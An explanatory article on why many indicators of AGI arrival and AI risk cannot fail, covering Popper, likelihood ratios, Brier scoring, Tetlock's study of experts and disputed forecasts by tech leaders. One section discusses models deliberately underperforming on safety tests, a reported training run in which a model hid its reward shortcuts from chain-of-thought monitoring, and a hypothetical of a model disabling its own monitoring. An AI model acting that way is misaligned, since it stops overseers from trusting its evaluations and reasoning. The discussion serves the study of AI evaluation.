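# Unfalsifiable and goalpost-moving indicators of AGI and AI risk

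## What an indicator is and what it means for one to fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, companies and critics disagree about how soon it will arrive and whether it could lead to catastrophe, and they support their views with indicators. An indicator is an observable event or measurement, such as a test score or a figure for economic growth, that someone offers as evidence of how near or how dangerous advanced AI is. It is informative only if it could have come out differently and the other result would have mattered. Many indicators don't meet this standard. People explain away results that go against them or change what they had said would count (goalpost-moving), and sometimes they choose a question that nobody will ever be able to settle. Critics accuse AI sceptics, AI companies and those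 who warn of catastrophe of doing this.

### A bet on a mathematics contest

An AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems, is an indicator with an unusually full record. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on AI risk, argued about whether this would happen by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

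Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in what AI can do, would rise from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would not change either probability.

The gold medal is a milestone, meaning a specific achievement that someone has tied to progress towards general intelligence. An indicator fires when the specified event happens or the measurement crosses the stated level. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score, so on Christiano's terms the indicator did not fire. It fired in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported a score of 35 points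 out of 42, graded by the olympiad's own coordinators.

Someone still had to decide that the event counted. Forecasters call this step resolution, and the written resolution criteria specify what counts as yes, who decides, and by when. On the betting site Manifold, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success. Traders argued about whether a newer model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems after the fact, until Christiano said that the system had to exist before the contest it was tested on. The market resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation, on December 9, 2025, nearly five months after the result.

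An existing challenge for olympiad AI required developers to release the system as open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky objected to this condition in advance and applied his 16% forecast to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. The winning Gemini system was not open source, so it would not have counted under the challenge's rule.

Careful wording does not remove the need for a judge. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) quotes a forecasting question about whether an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country will be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The date and the sum are clear enough, but someone has to decide what counts as "widely".

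### What a claim rules out

The best-known account of why advance commitments matter comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who compared Einstein's theory of gravitation with the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957). Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun's edge should look slightly out of place in photographs of an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition found this shift in 1919. Popper thought the theory would have been refuted if the expedition had found no shift.

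Adler's theory ran no such risk. Popper imagined one man who drowns a child and another who dies trying to save one. An Adlerian could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared commit a crime and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. Popper thought this ability to explain opposite acts, which Adler's admirers saw as a strength, was the theory's weakness. He wrote that a good theory is a "prohibition", and that a confirmation should count only when the prediction was risky, meaning that people without the theory would have expected something else.

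Refutation is less straightforward than the eclipse story suggests. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the surroundings. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief by making large enough changes to their other beliefs.

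The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two planets to illustrate the difficulty. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth must lie, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Both explanations protected the theory by adding an unseen planet, so nobody could have told from their form alone which was right.

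Popper came to accept much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he eventually granted that scientists properly adjust auxiliary assumptions, and he objected only to adjustments made solely to avoid refutation. Imre Lakatos, among others, took up the hard question of how to tell acceptable adjustments from unacceptable ones.

The olympiad bet also rested on auxiliary assumptions. Predicting that an AI would win gold by 2025 because powerful AI is near requires assuming that some laboratory makes a serious attempt, and Christiano noted that investment in theorem proving had been low. A gold medal is evidence that powerful AI is near only if the problems call for something like general reasoning. A former contestant and contest juror doubted this in the comments under Christiano's post, writing that a dedicated program might have scored 35 points on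 the five easier problems of 2015 while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth. In 2025 Gemini scored exactly 35 and missed the sixth problem, but it was a version of a general-purpose language model, not a dedicated solver. A sceptic and an enthusiast can both accept that result without giving up any central belief.

### How much a result should count

A probabilistic forecast doesn't rule out any outcome. If a forecast gives an 8% chance of a gold medal, it is compatible with either result. A result can therefore only shift an opinion, and the likelihood ratio measures how far it should. This ratio is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

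Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, explained the idea to fellow analysts at the CIA with the case of foreign troops moving up to a border. If such a movement is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2, and the odds of war double. If the troops would move just as readily either way, the ratio is 1, and the report should change nobody's mind, however alarming it sounds. The rule is a single multiplication:

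new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Christiano's figures fit this rule. Going from 25% to 40% means going from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 2 to 3, so he was in effect treating a gold medal as twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in a world where it does not. If the overall chance of gold is 8%, that ratio gives a chance of 12.8% in the first world and 6.4% in the second, so four contests without a gold should have lowered his 25% to just under 24%. The drop is small because he expected no gold anyway, but it cannot be zero, because if one result raises a probability, the other has to lower it. Someone who would grow more confident that AGI is near whether the machine won or lost is not using the contest as evidence.

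An indicator can also fire without providing much information. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this argument about the gold medal. On the difficulty scale of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five problems that the AI systems solved all rated 25 or below, and the one they missed rated 50. An earlier Gemini model had already solved a problem rated 30, and a specialised Google system had solved one rated 40. The 2025 contest therefore gave the AI systems almost no chance to show anything new, except perhaps greater reliability. Epoch AI had set out what different results might mean before the contest, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, so its later conclusion is harder to dismiss as an excuse. That conclusion doesn't contradict Christiano either, because he was judging from early 2022, when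 a gold medal looked remote, and by July 2025 earlier advances had already accounted for most of the surprise.

A likelihood ratio can also fall towards 1 without anyone noticing. Zlotnick described an analyst who doubts that a big power will invade its small neighbour. As threats, propaganda and military alerts pile up, the analyst comes to think that the big power means to bully its neighbour without invading. Troops then move to the border. Bullying explains this about as well as invasion does, so the ratio is close to 1 and the clearest warning of all hardly changes the odds. This is a numerical version of Duhem's difficulty, and it arises even though each of the analyst's steps was reasonable.

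### Scoring a forecast

Once questions resolve, forecasters are usually graded by the Brier score. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed squaring forecast errors in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), so that rain forecasters would have no reason to hedge or game the scoring. For yes-or-no questions, the modern score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Brier's original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The olympiad forecasts' scores are as follows.

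| Forecast of gold | Score if gold (what happened) | Score if no gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| A flat 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, and both did worse than a coin flip would have. One question is far too few to conclude much from, and Christiano wished for "a bigger portfolio of bets".

The score rewards forecasters for announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The choice of p doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

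The Brier score does little to separate good and bad forecasts of rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who always states the correct base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b). If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says 2% every year will average 0.0196, and one who says it can never happen will average 0.0200. The scores barely differ, even though the difference between the forecasts matters a great deal to anyone deciding on precautions. The paper recommends reporting other measures alongside the Brier score, including the logarithmic score, whose penalty is infinite if an event occurs after a forecast of 0%.

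### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

All of this assumes that some obtainable result would count against the claim. People who call a claim unfalsifiable may mean any of three things, each with a different remedy.

A claim is *unfalsifiable in principle* when no possible observation would count against it. Popper thought this of Freud's and Adler's theories. In AI, the view that machines only ever imitate understanding is unfalsifiable if its holder adds that nothing a machine does, and nothing anyone finds inside it, could show otherwise. More tests would not help, because the holder would have to change the claim before any result could count against it.

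A claim is *unfalsifiable in time* when some observation would count against it but nobody can make that observation soon enough to act on it. Christiano and Yudkowsky had this problem when they looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too would risk being wrong. They found no clean disagreement that "would resolve before the end of days". They discussed a bet on very fast economic growth before any AI catastrophe, but Christiano remarked that Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world ended. Such a claim is clear and may well be true. Its denial is just as hard to test in time, since another uneventful year settles neither. An earlier event on which the two sides disagree can help, if they can find one.

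A claim is *uncommitted* when observations could count against it but its holder never says which. Popper called vague prediction a soothsayer's trick and insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". This fault is the easiest to fix, because one can ask the holder which observations would count against the claim.

A prediction that AGI is coming can fall under different headings depending on what the speaker adds. "AGI is near" is uncommitted. "AGI within three years" can be refuted if there is an agreed test for AGI. "AGI within two centuries" is unfalsifiable within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

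Critics sometimes wrongly call a view untestable. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that the drowning-child example Popper used against Freud appears nowhere in Freud's clinical writings, and that Freud had said phobias in people with a normal sexual life would refute his theory of anxiety. It is worth checking first whether a view's holder has already said what would change their mind.

None of the three faults makes a claim false. But great confidence in a claim that doesn't commit to a testable prediction is suspect, because the confidence cannot have come from the claim surviving tests.

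### Why AI makes the problem acute

Brier's forecasters could check their predictions against the weather every few hours. Zlotnick's colleagues had fewer chances to check theirs, because the status quo nearly always continues, so most days don't test a forecast. He expected that analysts would need many trials to collect even a few informative ones. There are no past cases of AGI, or of a catastrophe caused by AI, to check against. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) note that because AGI is still hypothetical, a detailed understanding of present systems cannot establish with certainty what it will be like. They conclude that much of the dispute is about how technology and history develop, which no benchmark measures.

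The terms can also be interpreted loosely. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that they use "AGI" without a very precise definition, and companies have argued over the word in contracts. Adding a date to a prediction does not solve this problem by itself. Fisher and Severini recall the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. That date has passed, but Adams applied his law to thought itself, which has no unit of measurement, so someone could still argue that he was right.

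An indicator also depends on who judges it. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some of those who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would shield their own companies from competitors. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace much of the optimism about AI to political ideology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed". If any of them is partly right, many of the people best placed to say whether an indicator has fired also have a reason to prefer one answer. In the olympiad bet, outside graders marked the solutions, and the man who had given the lower probability confirmed that the bet had resolved yes. A company announcing that it had built AGI would face neither check unless someone had arranged it beforehand.

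## Features that leave an indicator unable to fail

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, that in recent months the company had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". The improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable", and superintelligence was "now in sight". Self-improvement is a reasonable indicator to choose, since an AI that speeds up AI research could bring much stronger systems sooner. But Zuckerberg gave no date, size or definition and didn't say who would judge the claim, so nothing that happened afterwards could have shown him to be wrong.

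### Date, size, definition and judge

An undated prediction that something will happen can come true but cannot fail, because the person who made it can always wait longer. Zuckerberg's claim that superintelligence is "in sight" is an example. He did write that the rest of the decade would probably be "the decisive period", but he meant decisive for how people will use the technology, not that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. A version of his claim that could fail might begin "By December 31, 2027". An undated "never", such as "No language model will ever make an original discovery in mathematics", could fail on any day, but no amount of waiting would confirm it. A sceptic who says "never" therefore takes a bigger risk than one who says "not soon", provided the other words are clear.

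An indicator also needs to specify how large a change would count. An AI tool that cuts the cost of training a model by 1% is improving AI, and so is one that doubles the pace of research, but only the second would suggest that superintelligence is close. A sceptic's remark that "progress is slowing" also leaves the amount unspecified. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old predictions by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, includes both vague and precise forecasts. A 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up "a significant number" of farms by 2000 can't be graded, because "significant" could mean almost any number. A 1987 forecast gave a figure that can be checked, predicting that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990.

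The predicted size has to be one on which the rival views disagree. Open Philanthropy points out that a forecaster can build a good record by sticking to easy questions, such as whether the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. If a laboratory's engineers already halve the computing needed for a given test score every year, another halving doesn't show whether AI is contributing. The claim should be about the savings AI systems find beyond those the engineers find, say a further 20%.

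The word "superintelligence" needs a definition. Fortune (2025) called it a vague term when reporting an Instagram video in which Zuckerberg made the same claim, and explained that it typically means AI that "vastly surpasses human capabilities in virtually all domains". That definition doesn't specify how large a margin is "vastly" or how many domains are "virtually all". A 1964 forecast was similarly vague, predicting that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Open Philanthropy asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, so whether the forecast came true depends on how strictly it is judged. Forecasters usually fix this problem by replacing the word with a task. For example, they might predict that one system, with the same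 tools and time, will outscore the median specialist in each of twenty listed professions. People can then agree on whether the prediction came true, even if they dispute whether such a system is superintelligent.

Finally, an indicator cannot fail if nobody can check it. Zuckerberg's evidence was inside his own company, and Futurism, a technology news site, noted that it was hard to say how revolutionary the progress was because he declined to give specifics. Even published numbers may not settle a forecast. Open Philanthropy commissioned researchers to grade old forecasts, including one from 1967 that put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts about AI can also become hard to check when they depend on a benchmark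 that its makers may retire or a figure that a company may stop publishing, so it helps to name a backup source.

With these repairs, the claim might read: "By December 31, 2027, AI systems working without human help will have cut the computing power Meta needs to reach a fixed test score by at least 20%, on top of any savings its engineers make. An outside auditor, whom Meta names today, will judge the result." Unlike "superintelligence is in sight", this claim could be proved wrong.

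That risk may be why people leave the details out. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, argued that prominent pundits have learned to appear to make risky predictions without making them. They describe a vivid future but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, thought this partly rational, because the world is full of surprises and being vague about them lets a pundit keep the trust of like-minded followers. A tournament prevents this vagueness by requiring an explicit probability that a well-defined outcome will occur by a set time.

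### Counting an indicator only when it fires

An indicator can be perfectly precise and still be unable to fail if the person using it ignores its silence. Suppose someone says that a jump in AI spending would show that AGI is near, but that a year without one would show nothing. As in the olympiad bet, if firing raises a belief, silence has to lower it, and a general rule gives the size of the drop. Let H be the hypothesis, E the event that the indicator fires, and P(H|E) the probability of H once E has happened. Then:

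P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The first product is the probability that H is true and the indicator fires, and the second is the probability that H is true and the indicator does not fire. If H is true, one or the other must happen, so the two products add up to P(H). Someone's belief before looking must therefore equal the average of their possible beliefs afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* puts this as "today's prior is our expectation for tomorrow's posterior", where the prior is the belief before the evidence and the posterior is the belief after it. Yudkowsky named the rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, though statisticians and philosophers had known it for decades.

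Suppose the prior for H is 0.30, and the indicator fires with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false. It therefore fires with probability 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it fires, the probability of H rises to 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.48, or 0.125. The table compares someone who follows the rule with someone who raises their probability to 0.46 when the indicator fires but leaves it at 0.30 when it doesn't.

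| Result | Chance of this result | Belief in H, following the rule | Belief in H, ignoring silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator fires | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Indicator stays silent | 0.48 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | | 0.30 | 0.38 |

A person who ignores silence is inconsistent, because they claim a probability of 0.30 now but expect, before looking, that their probability will average 0.38 afterward.

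The gap between 0.30 and 0.38 grows with each further indicator. If H is false and there are ten indicators like this one, independent of each other once we know whether H is true, four of them will fire on average. Each one that fires doubles the odds of H, and each silent one should divide them by three. When four fire, someone who counts all ten ends up with a probability of H below 1%, while someone who counts only those four ends up at 87% without misreporting anything. A long list of signs that AGI is near, or that AI progress has stalled, is therefore hard to assess unless its compiler also lists the signs that failed to appear.

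People who watch for rare warnings are partly right to treat silence as no evidence. If an alarm would probably stay silent this year even in a dangerous world, its silence should barely change anyone's belief. Suppose the alarm has a 5% chance of going off each year if the world is dangerous and a 1% chance if it isn't. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the world is dangerous should lower that only to 29% after one silent year. Rounding that to "no change" does little harm once, but after ten silent years the estimate should be 22%, and someone who rounds every year will still be at 30%.

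Anyone who is sure that AGI is near and expects every indicator to fire should gain little confidence when one does and lose a lot when one doesn't. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same pattern, in which an analyst suspects that a process with two outcomes does not have even odds. After five successes in a row, the analyst is 84% sure. A sixth success has an 80% chance of happening and would raise the figure to 90%, while a failure has a 20% chance and would lower it to 60%. The possible gain and loss cancel when weighted by their probabilities.

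Treating both results as confirmation is even worse. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. If an imprisoned woman was afraid, the accusers took her fear as proof of guilt. If she was calm, they took that as proof too, since they believed witches put on a bold front. Either argument might sound reasonable to someone following a single case, but Spee dealt with many cases and saw that the accusers used both. An AI sceptic does much the same by saying that a wrong answer proves a system cannot reason and that a right one proves it memorised the solution. The remedy is to write down, before anyone looks at the result, what one would believe if the indicator fired and what one would believe if it did not. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result,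 should equal the current belief.

The rule applies only while H stays the same. A person who starts with "AI will replace most programmers" and ends with "AI will change programming" can grow more confident throughout without breaking the rule. This is another reason to define the key words first.

### When danger and safety give the same reading

People who worry about AI can seem to reason like Spee's accusers. If a model fails a safety test, they call it dangerous, and if it passes, they say it may be hiding something. This reasoning can be coherent, but only within limits. Suppose someone thinks a model is safe with probability 70%, openly dangerous with probability 20%, and dangerous but able to conceal it with probability 10%. Suppose also that safe and concealing models always pass the test and openly dangerous ones always fail. After a pass, the probability of concealment rises from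 10% to 12.5%, so the pass is evidence of concealment. But anyone who accepts that increase must also accept that the total probability of danger falls from 30% to 12.5%.

If the openly dangerous possibility is ruled out, the test becomes useless. Every remaining model would pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's view. Tests of dangerous abilities have this problem when a model might recognise the test and hold back, because a low score then looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. Developers know this. The chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) asked of its own reassuring evidence, "Could this picture be significantly distorted by deception?"

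Such a test is better if researchers measure how often it misses a danger they know is there. They can train copies of a model to hide an ability they know it has, then count how often the test uncovers it. If the test never does, a low score from a model that wasn't trained this way means very little. If the test uncovers the ability in nine copies out of ten, a low score is reassuring, at least to the extent that the model would hide things the way the copies do.

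An indicator that starts out useful can also lose its value. A model takes a shortcut when it earns a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, and one way to catch this is to read the reasoning it writes before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's Gemini 4 Argon report on a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the first figure would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

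Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions during the run, so the model seems to have taken more shortcuts while mentioning them less. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google took as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any released model, so we can't infer from it how often this happens elsewhere.

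The figures allow a rough estimate of how much a reviewer should infer when the reasoning mentions no shortcut. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a given solution contains a shortcut, and assumes that honest solutions never mention any. At the start of the run, seeing no mention should have lowered that chance to about 5%, but by the end only to about 13%. A reviewer still relying on the early figure would have underestimated the risk by a factor of almost three, even though the reasoning looked just as clean. Reviewers can address this by checking the solutions themselves as well as the reasoning, and by rechecking the link between the two whenever the training changes.

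### Questions that settle too late

A question can have every feature discussed so far and still resolve after the decision it was supposed to inform. This happens even in careful research. In a study Tetlock began in the 1980s, experts made political forecasts up to 25 years ahead. According to Open Philanthropy, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when he published the results in 2005.

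Suppose a government must decide in 2028 whether to restrict the training of the largest models, and the question is whether AI will have escaped human control by 2040. Twelve years of data would arrive after the decision, and if the answer is yes, nobody may be able to act on it. The solution, as before, is to choose an earlier event whose likelihood the two sides disagree about. They might ask whether, by the end of 2027, an outside laboratory will find a leading model switching off its own monitoring in more than 1% of trials where doing so would help it finish a task. If those who expect a loss of control give this finding a 60% chance and those who don't give it 30%, someone who thinks a loss of control is 30% likely should raise that estimate to 46% if the finding occurs and lower it to about 20% if it doesn't.

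Relying on the early event gives the government some evidence in 2028, but less certainty than waiting would. The event is evidence about 2040 only if behaviour in small trials carries over to powerful systems in the world, and either side could later say that assumption was wrong.

### Weak indicators and vague claims

An indicator that moves beliefs only slightly is weak but not unfalsifiable. Suppose an indicator fires with probability 42% if hypothesis H is true and 40% if it is false, for a likelihood ratio of 1.05. A 30% belief in H rises to 31% if the indicator fires and falls to a little over 29% if it doesn't. Few people would bother to check one such indicator, but twenty independent ones, all firing, would raise the belief to 53%. Adding indicators doesn't help if their user never counts a failure to fire as evidence against H, because the total then reflects how many indicators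 someone chose to list. One can tell the two cases apart by asking how much the person's belief would change if the indicator didn't fire. "Not much" is an acceptable answer if the expected effect of firing is equally modest, or if the indicator was unlikely to fire anyway.

A vague claim can still be true. Open Philanthropy notes that people can grade an imprecise forecast if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. Someone who said in 2020 that AI would get much better at writing software was right on any reasonable reading, though they gave no date and no measure of "much better".

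More often, different readings give different results. Another forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecasters plainly foresaw something real, but it is impossible to say how much credit they deserve.

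Open Philanthropy admits that it states most of its forecasts about grants imprecisely, because the things that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible or too expensive to pin down. Colleagues can still learn from such a forecast what someone expects, but it shouldn't later count as a success.

Zuckerberg may also have been right about self-improvement. Futurism wrote that his remark could be a fib, a very generous reading of events, or a clue that he was closer to profound change than almost anyone realised, and his letter is consistent with all three.

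## How missed predictions are explained away

Zuckerberg's claim was too vague to be proven wrong. People whose clearer predictions fail can still keep the beliefs behind them by explaining the failures away. The fullest evidence on how people do this comes from *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's long study of political experts.

### What experts said when they were wrong

Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years, and WNYC Studios puts the number of predictions he analysed at more than 82,000. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that many of the experts struggled to beat random guesses. Their subjects included the fate of the Soviet Union. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), liberals in the 1980s were sure that Ronald Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives were sure that the Soviet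 Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse embarrassed advisers in both camps, and both found ways to rationalise their errors.

Tetlock sorted the explanations into seven kinds. Some experts said the conditions attached to their forecast were never met, or that an outside shock had upset the forecast. Some said the event had nearly happened, or that it would still happen and only their timing was wrong. Others said they had made the right mistake, that an unlikely outcome happened to occur, or that politics is too chaotic for anyone to predict.

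Any of these excuses can be true. An expert who expected Communist hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could fairly point out that the hardliners briefly seized power in August 1991. But Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that experts commonly called their own failed predictions near misses, while almost nobody made the same allowance for other people. Tetlock also adjusted the scores to give credit for near misses and prudent mistakes, but this did not close the gap between the weaker forecasters and the rest.

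He also checked this more directly. Before an outcome was known, he asked experts how likely it would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it would be if the main rival view was right. Those two numbers determine how much the expert's confidence in their view should change afterwards, as Christiano's numbers did for the olympiad bet. Experts who lost these "reputational bets" tended to change their confidence less than their own numbers required.

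The problem was worst among experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who liked simple theories and firm conclusions. He reported this pattern in a 1999 paper and again in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002). Collins adds that forecasters who began the study confident of their skill sounded by the end like radical sceptics about forecasting.

### A famous case that may not have happened

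Writers on failed predictions often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the group decided that its goodness had averted the flood, believed more firmly, and began to seek converts.

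In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely false. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the date. Afterwards, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. Riecken had joined under cover, and the group treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night, he mocked Martin's first explanation of the failure. She wrote the message about the averted flood only after he came back into the house and announced that his doubts were gone.

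Kelly also found that the researchers interpreted similar events differently. In early December, Martin's group spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery lots, yet the book describes this period as one of little recruiting. The book cites a similar lecture Martin gave to an air force sergeant on December 18 as an example of vigorous recruiting.

Studies of other groups have mostly found that a failed prophecy reduces recruiting. Some scholars still hold that many groups survive one, although Kelly objects that surviving groups are easier to find and study than defunct ones. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that people who miss a forecast about AI will refuse to change their views. Only some do, and telling which requires checking what each of them said afterwards.

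### Right but late

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicted in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, judged the first prediction mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade.

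Taken alone, the second prediction is a respectable revision. Musk moved the date by a stated amount, one year, and replaced "probably" with "for sure", so a second miss would count more against him. It would be a problem if he missed the new deadline of December 31, 2026 and then predicted 2027 with the same confidence. If a forecaster says every year that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within twelve months, and those probabilities are sound, the chance of missing once is 20% and the chance of missing three times in a row is 0.8%. "Only the timing was wrong" is easy to believe after one miss, but after three it is much more likely that the forecaster's method is wrong.

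A forecaster can give a more specific date without being more confident in it. In 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to "100k" that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The company missed that date, and his next forecast was that AGI would come in 2026, "more likely than not". Lowering his confidence was reasonable after he had been too optimistic, and the new forecast still had a date. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, was more specific, giving a month for each of his revised estimates.

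Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has used a looser version. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He was describing the general trend, and an error of that size would be small over a decade, but it is large for his more specific forecasts. In March 2025 he expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, so an allowance of two years could double the shortest wait.

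Sceptics' predictions can also miss their dates. Asked when the AI bubble would burst, the AI researcher François Chollet suggested 2026, with a question mark, and added that "What cannot go on forever eventually stops." If 2026 ends without a crash, the suggested date will have been wrong, but the added remark can't be proved wrong because it sets no deadline. Anyone who falls back on it should say how much longer the boom would have to last before they changed their mind.

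### Changing the scope afterwards

Amodei's best-known forecast led to a different kind of dispute. On March 10, 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said he thought "we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he added, AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". The 90% forecast was therefore due by September 10, 2025, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Three days after he spoke, Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced".

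*2025 in AI predictions* graded the forecast "False in the relevant sense" and called the number of lines the wrong measure. In October 2025, Amodei said at a Salesforce conference that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

The transcript partly supports both sides. Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. But he was answering a question about AI's effect on employment in general, and nothing in his answer limits the forecast to a few companies. He said plainly that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether it was secure. Anyone who thought he was predicting that 90% of programmers would be out of work by September misread him.

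Tetlock's list does not include the defence of reading a forecast more narrowly after the fact, which changes what the forecast said instead of explaining why it failed. This is fair when the original words support the narrower reading and the forecaster accepts less credit for it. "AI will write 90% of the code at Anthropic" would have surprised far fewer people in March 2025 than the broad version did, so its success is weaker evidence of Amodei's foresight than the broad version's success would have been.

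The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the technology behind today's AI, has relied on a similar distinction. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he suggested that the gains from building larger models might already be running out. Much more capable models followed. Marcus has replied that the faults he described, such as unreliability and the tendency to make things up, remained. He had discussed those faults in the essay, so he didn't invent this narrower claim later. But most people would take the title to mean that progress was stalling, and the persistence of those faults doesn't show that it was.

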